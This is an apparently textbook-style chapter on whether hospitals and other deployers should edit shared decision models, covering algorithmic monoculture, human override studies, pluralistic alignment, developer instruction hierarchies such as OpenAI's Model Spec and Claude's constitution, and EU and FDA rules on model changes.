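*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes two complaints about arbitrary decisions. One is that similar people get different results, for example because their cases go to different decision-makers who are each consistent but differ from one another. The other is that a rule has no good reason behind it, even if people apply it consistently. The patient can make the first complaint even if B treats all its own patients alike. To answer it, B needs a reason why its patients should face a different rule.

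In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) doubt that an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone, except in special circumstances. A lender that uses a foolish rule loses money, but it has no general duty to applicants to run its business well. Hospitals are arguably a special case, because they have a duty to act for their patients' good.

Consistency also makes a model easier to validate. Suppose an edit changes the treatment of 100 patients a year at one hospital, and 7 of them turn out to have the infection. The true rate could be from about 3% to 14%, so the hospital can't tell whether these patients' risk is above a 5% threshold. If fifty similar hospitals made the same edit, they could pool the results from 5,000 such patients and narrow the range to between 6.3% and 7.7%. They couldn't do this if each hospital made a different edit.

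Audits become harder too. B will miss more infections than A even if both use the model equally well, because B has chosen to accept more missed cases in return for fewer needless treatments. If an auditor ranks hospitals by missed cases, the ranking will reflect this difference in values.

Finally, a common rule limits the damage one person's prejudice can do. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

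### The case for local control

The same threshold can have different effects in different places. A rural hospital whose patients live two hours away has a reason to treat at a lower risk, since a patient who gets worse at home may not return in time. A hospital with many frail patients has a reason to treat only at a higher risk, because the drug will harm more of them. Both can still agree with a city hospital about how bad each outcome is.

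People also disagree about the outcomes themselves. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that someone asked Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics, whether ethical codes for medical AI would have to vary by ZIP code. Kohane answered that models can and should reflect local differences. His Human Values Project compares language models' decisions with those of communities in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States.

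Adjusting a model to local values can be difficult. Kohane judged which patient was more urgent in each of 200 simulated pairs, then gave some of these decisions to language models as guidance. GPT-4 then agreed with him more often, but Claude agreed less often and became less consistent with its earlier answers. The study used 2024 models and one doctor's decisions, so the result mainly supports testing each adjustment at the site that will use it.

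The danger of repeating one choice everywhere is the argument for local control that has received the most theoretical attention. Kohane estimates that a health system's AI could redirect billions of dollars by approving 3% fewer requests for care. A single doctor or insurance clerk who became slightly stricter could not have that effect.

### When everyone relies on one model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even when nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

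In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firm that hires second takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. The result depends on two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is still better, on average, than the second choice on that list.
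- The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the other firm used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people if both used recruiters.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely to come from a recruiter, and 0.46 times as likely to come from the algorithm. Recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, but once both have switched, their two hires are worth an average of 2.47 in total, compared with 2.48 when both used recruiters. If the first firm overlooks the best candidate, a second recruiter may catch the mistake, whereas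 with the algorithm the second firm uses the same mistaken ranking.

The loss in this example is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, though it leaves open whether this holds in other models. The theorem also assumes that firms compete for the same people. Hospitals A and B don't compete for patients, since B can treat its own whatever A does.

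Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three reject 1 creditworthy applicant in 1,000. If they share a model, all three reject the same 1 in 10, though none makes more mistakes than before. Creel and Hellman argue that this systematic exclusion is the real moral problem with arbitrary algorithms. They add that it can arise even when lenders use different algorithms built on the same data, so buying from different vendors may not help.

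Language models could spread a value judgement in the same way, since most of the models Chandak and colleagues tested answered almost uniformly on cases that divided physicians. But variety among deployments protects people only if they can seek a second decision. A man refused a prostate biopsy can look for a hospital with a lower threshold, but someone with sepsis doesn't have time to look, and a family that a child welfare agency decides to investigate can't turn to another agency.

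### How well do people use discretion?

The case for local control is stronger if the people closest to a decision use their freedom well. The best evidence on whether they do comes from overrides in child welfare and bail.

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began scoring reports of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 to help its call workers decide which to investigate. The highest-risk reports were flagged, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A software fault miscalculated some scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues check whether the workers noticed. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they often had correct information that the model lacked. In data on 11,802 referrals, they investigated 66% of flagged reports, and still investigated 57% of those flagged by mistake. When the displayed score was between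 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others.

Another team studied racial disparities under the same tool and later repeated the analysis with corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. This comparison makes the workers look slightly better than it should, because it assumes that the tool alone would have led to an investigation of every child it rated as high risk. Those children were 58% of the total, a larger share than the workers investigated. The gap was 7.8 points before the tool was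 introduced, so the workers mostly kept the tool from widening the gap and barely reduced it.

Correcting the data also reversed the comparison between the tool alone and workers using it. The tool went from 4.5 points more accurate to 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that discretion can work. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 cases in another American child welfare agency, where teams of social workers could consult a similar score for some families but not for others, and were free to ignore it. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score left them more time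 for things it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that a mandatory cutoff would have done worse, but they relied on simulations because no group in the trial followed the score alone.

Judges did much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. They overrode 18% of an algorithm's recommendations. A judge who released fewer people than the algorithm recommended might have been bad at predicting misconduct or just more cautious. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They used the nearly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges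 to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to become stricter after hearing that a different defendant had committed a violent crime while on release.

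The same method could make audits fairer when hospitals use different thresholds. An auditor would compare B's results with those B would have had if it had used the original model to choose the same share of its patients for treatment. If B had changed only its threshold, the results would match, and the audit would not penalize B for its values. If B had also redrawn a risk curve, the comparison would show whether the edit had made the model better or worse at identifying sick patients. The auditor would still need to find out what happened to the patients B sent home.

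Decision-makers' own interests also affect how they use discretion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed. A hospital manager who fears a lawsuit might similarly lower a threshold and describe the change as a response to local needs.

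### What this means for edits

All these workers and judges were overriding individual outputs, not editing the model. The Allegheny workers caught errors because they knew things about a family that the model had missed, and someone editing the model can't know such things about future cases. The right response to the fault in Allegheny's software was to fix it for everyone, and the workers' overrides could have helped the county find the fault.

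The findings about judges suggest a risk of edits, though the comparison is imperfect. If a judge wrongly believes that defendants from another state are especially dangerous, an edit based on that belief would apply it to every defendant, including those whose own judge would not have shared it. But some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency. An edit need not depend on what the editor heard that morning, because it applies the same rule every day and a committee can test it on old cases first.

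Moving a threshold also affects the decisions of people who can override the recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the recommendations changed the judges' decisions even though the predictions had stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A doctor at B might likewise find it harder to justify treating the patient at 7% when the screen advises against it. B's editor therefore influences treatment decisions even though the doctors are formally free to make their own.

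Local control might be worth having even if it adds little accuracy, because people may refuse to use a model they can't change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' test scores for money. When people had to accept a statistical model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 76% chose it, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when its forecasts were fixed, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 points, and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2.

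This suggests that a little local control might be enough to win doctors' acceptance. For example, a vendor could let hospitals choose thresholds between 4% and 6%. But the participants were adjusting single forecasts and were paid only for accuracy, so they had no disagreement about values to settle. A range of 4% to 6% would not help a hospital whose patients want 10%, even if its doctors liked having some control.

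### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms, which would treat the patient at 7% differently.

**Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. If it is reasonable to consider a missed infection anywhere from 9 to 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, the model would recommend treatment when the chance of infection is above 10%, recommend against it below 5%, and present both options in between. It could tell a patient in that middle range, for example, that treatment makes sense for anyone who thinks a missed infection is at least 13 times as bad.

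Offering a range of reasonable answers works well in a consultation but not for an automatic alert, which has to either sound or stay silent. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model will present treatment as optional for a patient who almost certainly needs it. Sorensen and colleagues call this false balance, and suggest that models could also state how much support each answer has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several views, which an earlier system did by combining several models.

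**Steerable pluralism** means that a model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to. If the hospitals steer the model, A's will use a ratio of 19 and B's a ratio of 9, so the conflict remains. If the patient steers it, the advice will be the same at both hospitals. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts this kind of personalisation by the patient as a form of steerable pluralism.

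It can be hard to check that steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares models' decisions with organisations' policies, found that models with similar accuracy in one field could differ greatly in how well they followed the process an organisation wanted. Suppose only 4% of B's patients have a risk between 5% and 10%. A language model that ignored B's instruction and kept using 5% would still give the answer B wanted in 96% of cases. B would notice the problem only by testing the model on patients in that range.

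**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a given population would. If 60% of people would choose treatment at a risk of 7%, the model recommends it 60% of the time. Such a model is useful for predicting survey results, but it could by chance give opposite advice to two identical patients at the same hospital. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. A medical model that gives the same answer every time is therefore not at fault merely because physicians would disagree on the answer.

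### Differences between patients and between hospitals

The table compares ways of treating patients with a 7% risk. It assumes that A and B have equal numbers of these patients, that 60% overall would choose treatment if they understood the options, and that each patient's choice affects nobody else.

| Policy | Patients who get what they would choose |
|---|---|
| A treats and B does not, with the same mix of patients at each | 50% |
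| Both follow a model that recommends treatment at random 60% of the time | 52% |
| Both treat everyone | 60% |
| A treats and B does not, where 80% of A's patients and 40% of B's want treatment | 70% |
| Both ask each patient | Up to 100% |

Local thresholds do better than a common threshold when they follow a real difference between the hospitals' patients. Otherwise they do worse than a common threshold and slightly worse than the random model. Asking each patient does best because most of the disagreement is within each hospital.

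The hospitals could therefore share a procedure instead of a threshold. They would use the same model, ask patients the same questions and apply each patient's own threshold, within the limits that the law and the developer set. At either hospital, a patient with a 7% risk would get treatment if they feared a missed infection more than the drug, and go home without it if they feared the drug more. Patients with the same risk would get different treatment only because they wanted different things. The hospitals could still pool their data to validate the model, although any error in its predictions would affect patients at both.

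This resolves the conflict only for patients who can say what they want. Each hospital needs a default for the rest, and there is a good case for sharing one, because neither hospital knows these patients' wishes. A hospital could depart from the shared default by showing that its patients differ, but a physician's preference would not be enough.

Asking patients also does not create more beds. If B uses a 10% threshold because it is full, it will still send some patients at 7% home, even if they want to stay. Making A use 10% as well would treat the two groups equally, but it would take treatment from A's patients without helping B's. Transferring patients or giving B more staff would be better. In the meantime, B should tell patients that it is short of beds so they can try hospital A.

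People affected by lending and child welfare decisions can't set their own thresholds, so someone still has to choose between a common rule and local ones. Local thresholds are easier to defend in lending, because a borrower needs only one approval and so benefits when lenders disagree. A family can't choose its child welfare agency, so it doesn't benefit when neighbouring counties use different thresholds. A county that wants a different threshold should be able to justify it, for example by showing that it offers better services to the families it investigates.

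## Who may change what, and who answers for it?

A hospital with a good reason to depart from a shared default still needs permission to change the model. The developer locks part of the model's behaviour and lets customers change the rest. The law adds further limits, and may treat a hospital that changes too much as if it had built the system. Even when the developer and the law both allow an edit, a parent may never learn that someone raised their child's risk score, or whom to ask about it.

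### What developers allow

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude also set out who can change a model's behaviour. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on writing such documents.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new version has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI (2025) set out that order in the previous version:

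| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | The business that builds an application on the model | OpenAI; the business can also replace the Spec's defaults at this level |
| User | The person typing | OpenAI or the business; the user can also replace the Spec's defaults at this level |
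| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | The business or the user, even by implication |

The "developer" in this table is OpenAI's customer. When a hospital deploys the model, the developer is the hospital or its software supplier. Anthropic calls the same party the "operator", which is less confusing.

The levels matter most when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to insult them. The model should comply, because the rule against abuse is a default that users can easily override, but it should not help any user make a bomb. Truthfulness and objectivity fall between these two cases. A business or user can change them only with an explicit instruction, so that the model does not depart from them because of a hint.

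Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. It calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. In its announcement, Anthropic says it keeps "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours and otherwise gives Claude the reasons behind its guidance, so that Claude can apply them to new situations. Operators can change Claude's defaults, restrict what it does, and widen or narrow what users may change, but they can't turn it against the users it is serving. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

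Neither document necessarily describes the exact product a hospital buys. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. OpenAI started offering healthcare configurations of its models to outside businesses on 24 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A hospital should ask the vendor which rules apply to its version.

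### One instruction under both documents

Suppose a cancer centre runs an assistant that answers patients' questions and gives it a standing instruction to put comfort before a longer life. A man with advanced cancer writes that he wants to live as long as possible, whatever the side effects.

Under the Spec, the centre's instruction outranks the man's request, and no hard rule forbids the instruction. But the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. The centre probably had in mind patients who had not said what they wanted, so the sensible reading is that the model should discuss treatments that might prolong his life. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec also says the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. The model may tell the man how hard the treatment could be, but it should not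 assume that he will eventually prefer comfort.

Claude should reach much the same answer through different reasoning. Under its constitution, Claude is to treat an operator roughly as a new employee treats a reasonably trusted employer, and to follow instructions that have a plausible legitimate purpose. A preference for comfort care has such a purpose. In cases the operator did not anticipate, Claude should consider what the operator would most likely want, and few cancer centres would want it to ignore a patient's stated goal.

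The documents differ more if the centre also forbids the assistant to discuss chemotherapy with anyone expected to live less than a year, even if they ask. Claude could comply, but it should tell the man that it can't help with this question, and it should not lead him to believe that no treatment exists. The protection is less definite under the Spec, where truthfulness is a default that a business can explicitly override. OpenAI's "red lines" rule out using its models to manipulate people, but someone would have to decide whether silence about chemotherapy amounts to manipulation.

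For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI makes further promises about transparency, including that customisation will not override anything above the guideline level. It encourages businesses to follow these promises but does not require them to, so the man has less assurance in the cancer centre's app than he would have using ChatGPT at home.

The company gives businesses this latitude because it trusts that those "who impose overly restrictive rules" will lose customers in an open market. This is reasonable for a shopping assistant, but a cancer patient did not choose the centre's software, can't see its instructions, and will not change hospitals because of them.

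All this concerns what the models should do, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic says something similar about Claude. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions, the standing text that developers and deployers place above a user's request. The papers contradicted one another on how well such text controls a model. Several reported that models follow values their developers built in, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values that users define. Neumann and colleagues warn that regulators who inspect the text may get a "false sense of control". The cancer centre runs the same risk, and it also can't see all the instructions that rank above its own.

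### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) defended layered permission in *Personalisation within Bounds*. They expected that if everyone could have a language model aligned to their own preferences, people would gain models that were more useful to them and better at representing groups that average preferences leave out. They also expected risks, including dependence on the model, loss of privacy, and models that reinforce a user's prejudices. They proposed a framework with three tiers, in which governments set restrictions that nobody can lift, organisations add their own restrictions and requirements, and individuals tailor the model within what remains.

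In the infection example, the law might forbid thresholds that depend on ethnicity, the hospital might allow any threshold from 2% to 10%, and the patient would choose within that range. A threshold of 2% means counting a missed infection as 49 times as bad as a needless treatment, and 10% means counting it as 9 times as bad. If a patient wanted 1%, a ratio of 99, the hospital would refuse. The hospital's bounds are therefore a value judgement about how much caution is too much.

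Unelected developers currently set many of the bounds for language models. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI says it does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But writing rules that nobody can override also involves some of that adjudication. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. Respondents can influence the text but can't veto it. The legal scholar Yuval Shany raises a related concern about Anthropic in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.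 He praises the constitution's transparency but notes that it gives the company's own interests general precedence over those of operators and users.

Developers can reply that somebody has to set limits before a model is released, and that legislatures have been slow to do it. This reply is convincing for a ban on helping to build biological weapons, which almost everyone would support, but less so for rules on treating dying patients, where reasonable people disagree and developers have no special knowledge. The objection therefore supports keeping developers' fixed rules few and leaving contested medical trade-offs to bodies that patients can hold to account.

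OpenAI's design partly answers this question. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Most of the Model Spec consists of defaults, but a default that a hospital never examines affects its patients in the same way as a fixed rule.

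### When a hospital becomes the provider

The EU AI Act places most of the duties for a high-risk system on its provider. A hospital that only uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

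A hospital takes on the longer list if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and if it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. Three cases show where the line might fall:

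- A vendor's assessment covers thresholds from 4% to 10%, and a hospital moves its threshold from 5% to 8%. The vendor planned for this, so the hospital remains a deployer.
- A physician redraws the blood-pressure curve, which the vendor's assessment never mentioned. If the new curve changes the model's accuracy enough to affect compliance, the hospital becomes the provider.
- A hospital instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency. It has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system by writing one sentence.

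A new provider must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment and keep monitoring it. The original provider is no longer responsible for that version, though it normally has to share the information the new provider needs.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and emergency patient triage. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Hospitals still face limits on editing in the meantime, because EU medical device law already places a manufacturer's obligations on anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December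 2026, also cover software and can treat whoever substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

Making whoever changes a system answer for the change is fair, but it may discourage good edits. A small hospital that discovers the misleading asthma pattern might not be able to afford a conformity assessment. It could leave the model unchanged and rely on doctors to override it, or ask the vendor to make the edit for every customer. Asking the vendor is better for a factual error, which affects everyone, but worse for a value judgement, because it would apply one hospital's preference to patients everywhere.

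The Act also does little to ensure that patients learn about edits. For the listed uses, deployers must tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Neither provision mentions local changes, so a parent could learn that a model scored their child without learning that the hospital raised the score.

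### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device usually needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission before it makes a significant change. This suits a pacemaker better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every year. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer obtain permission in advance. Under the guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

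- A description of the planned modifications
- A protocol for making, testing and releasing them, including what results would count as acceptable
- An assessment of their benefits and risks and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

For example, the maker of a sepsis alert could plan to retrain it each year on recent records. The protocol might require the new version to catch at least as many cases as the old one in every age group. If it does, the maker can release it without a new application. If it catches fewer cases among infants, the maker can't release it under the plan.

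A plan can also allow a device to differ between sites, so a vendor could include local adjustment of the threshold between 4% and 6%. But the plan belongs to the manufacturer, and it covers a hospital's own edit only if it describes that type of edit and both the hospital and the manufacturer follow the approved protocol. If the authorised device already gives hospitals a threshold control, moving it within the permitted range is ordinary use and needs no plan. A hospital that redraws a curve on its own is outside the plan. If the edit significantly changes the device's performance, safety or intended use, the hospital may count as a remanufacturer, with its own regulatory duties.

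Much hospital software never reaches the FDA. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ article, notes that emergency departments' risk scores are often locally developed and unregulated, and that the generative AI used in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated. A change control plan is a useful model for these tools, but no regulator will ask for one.

Even where plans apply, they are designed to control performance and don't address whose values a change reflects. If a plan lets a threshold vary between 4% and 6%, the hospital can choose to count a missed case as anywhere from 24 to about 16 times as bad as a needless treatment. The FDA can check that the device works safely across this range, but it does not ask whether the hospital consulted any patients before choosing a threshold.

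### A label for values

Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues propose in *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026) that medical AI carry a label disclosing its values. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the paper as part of the RAISE project (Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare), led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School.

Their simplest example is a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so the influence of money isn't visible in either.

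Training on more patient records would not remove such influences, because the records already reflect the habits and incentives of the hospitals that produced them. Goldberg and colleagues instead propose testing each system on a large library of vignettes, short cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers, hospital leaders, ethicists and others would help validate the cases and answer them, showing how each group tends to resolve each conflict. The "Values In the Model" label would show how closely the system's choices match each group's. It could also show whether the system leans towards intervention or restraint, and whether its developer deliberately trained it to favour one side.

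In one case, a young woman is in hospital with heart complications of anorexia. She refuses oral supplements and her food intake has not increased over the past 24 hours, but her weight has been stable since she was admitted. Her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Of the clinicians asked, 47% put more weight on protecting her autonomy and 53% on preventing imminent harm. Fourteen language models were also split. Some favoured the tube, some deferred to the patient or recommended watchful waiting, and some brought up legal liability.

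This case shows why a label should give the full split of answers for each group, not just the model's agreement with the majority. A model that recommends the tube would match the majority of clinicians even though 47% disagreed with that choice. With the full split, a hospital can see when a model's answer falls on one side of an open question. Individual answers to the cases are also safer to publish than a summary such as "puts autonomy first", which would depend on who labelled the options, as the VALUEPRISM profiles did.

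A label needs good data, but Basu wrote in March 2026 that no empirical data existed to fill one in, and his own pilot covered two cases. The Human Values Project, an international effort led by Kohane's department at Harvard, could supply more. According to Mount Sinai's account of a lecture Kohane gave there in December 2025, the project measures how models respond to ethical dilemmas by default and how far people can align them. A hospital needs both results, because a model with defaults it dislikes may still be suitable if the model responds well to instructions. Harvard Magazine reports that the project also compares countries, which could show whether a label based on American clinicians' answers would mislead a hospital in rural India.

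Goldberg and colleagues also recommend ongoing checks. Developers may train new models on published vignettes, on purpose or by accident, so the library would need fresh cases. A logging system called MEDLOG would record what a model did with real patients and in what clinical context. Logs could reveal a model that respects patients' wishes in vignettes but not on a busy ward. But they would miss a good deal of use, because many doctors, Kohane said in the same lecture, already consult AI tools such as OpenEvidence without their health systems' oversight.

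### Does the label stay true after an edit?

A label describes the version that someone tested. If a hospital then instructs the model to favour watchful waiting for back pain, the label no longer describes what the hospital's patients get. The vendor can cause the same problem by updating the underlying model.

When a hospital moves a threshold, the ratio on the label goes out of date but is easy to correct. If the hospital raises the threshold from 5% to 10%, it can replace 19:1 with 9:1. A curve edit is harder to describe because it changes the effective ratio only for some patients. With the threshold at 5%, after an edit that doubles one group's odds, the label would need to give 38:1 for that group and 19:1 for most patients, assuming the original predictions were accurate.

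Running the vignettes again might not reveal such an edit. In the sepsis model's sample, 19 of 5,000 children had blood pressure more than 20 points below normal for their age. If a hospital tested the edited model on 100 randomly chosen cases from similar children, the chance that none had such a reading would be about 68%. The edited model would then give the same results as the original, and the hospital might conclude that the model's values had not changed. The hospital needs to add cases from the part of the curve it has edited, and some from just outside that part for comparison.

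So a label should carry a version number, a date and a list of the local edits made since the test. The vendor could be responsible for the tested version and the hospital for the list. This would also help a patient who moves between hospitals that use the same product, since the labels would differ only in the edits each hospital had chosen.

### Do clinicians have time for this?

Regulators have largely relied on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. Toro-Tobon notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that a clinician review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention.

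The article gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's verdict could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and risking a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. The doctor is free to choose, but because of the extra work and personal risk, a doctor in this position may end up following the model's values even while disagreeing with them.

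Workload is also a problem. If an alert fires for 40 children a day and a proper check takes five minutes each, the checks take more than three hours a day. A hospital that can't spare this time will get quicker, worse checks, but its records will still show that a clinician reviewed every case.

The objection is a strong argument against making clinicians the last safeguard for every output, but it doesn't show that their review is useless. The call workers in Allegheny County caught some of the software's faulty scores, though far from all. Clinicians are most useful when they have information the model lacks, and least useful as a general check on a system whose workings they can't see.

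Editing can save clinicians time, because they correct a curve once instead of overriding the same mistake every week. The sepsis edits took a single video call. But an edit can also create work that the editor may not see. If it adds 200 alerts a year and each takes a nurse and a doctor 15 minutes, it uses 100 hours of staff time a year. Somebody also has to follow up on the results, and if the hospital leaves this to volunteers, probably nobody will do it.

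Clinicians should have paid time to review edits and the power to stop one, but they should not have to answer alone for an edit's effects. The developer should answer for the model it supplied and for the accuracy of what it disclosed. The hospital should answer for adopting the edit, since it decides who may edit and can reverse the result. The editor should answer for giving an honest reason and for checking what they reasonably could. A doctor on the ward should answer for how they treat their patients, and can do that properly only if they know about the edit.

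### A record for each edit

To divide responsibility in this way, a hospital needs to know who made an edit and why. An adequate record would name the author, give the reason and the type of judgement, identify the people affected and any differences between subgroups, set a review date, and explain how to appeal. A note such as "raised low end" in GAM Changer's history panel would not be enough. The fuller record would also meet much of what accountability for reasonableness requires, if people outside the editing team can read it.

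The table shows such a record for the low blood-pressure edit to the sepsis model, filled in as a hospital might if it adopted the edited version. The change, the original reason and the sample count come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest is invented.

| Entry | Low blood-pressure edit |
|---|---|
| Change | Sets the blood-pressure score to 0.38 for every reading more than 15 points below normal for the child's age. The previous version is saved as 2.3. |
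| Author | Emergency paediatrician, named in full. The hospital's safety committee approved the edit and is responsible for it. |
| Reason | Very low blood pressure is a danger sign, but the model's risk fell as readings dropped below −15. Most readings below −20 are probably errors. The author considers a false alarm less serious than a missed case. |
| Type of judgement | Mixed. For genuine readings, a factual claim that the model underestimates the danger. For faulty readings, a preference for false alarms, which the 5% threshold already includes. |
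| People affected | Children with readings below −15. In a sample of 5,000, 19 had readings below −20. Before release, count those between −15 and −20, and count how many children would newly reach the threshold. |
| Subgroup effects | Not yet known. Compare extra alerts and confirmed sepsis by age, sex and ethnic group. Check infants separately, since faulty readings may be more common among them. |
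| Review date | After 60 children have reached the threshold only because of the edit, or after six months, whichever comes first. |
| Means of appeal | A clinician can override any alert at once. Parents and staff can ask the committee to review the edit. It must reply in writing within 30 days and can restore version 2.3. |

The figure of 60 comes from the 5% threshold. If the true rate of sepsis among these children were 5%, the chance of finding no cases in 60 would be 0.95^60, or just under 5%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the edit was triggering treatment at a lower risk than the hospital intended. The reviewers should count confirmed cases of sepsis, not children who received treatment, because the edit increases the number of children treated. If they found a few cases, the question would remain open and the committee would have to set another date.

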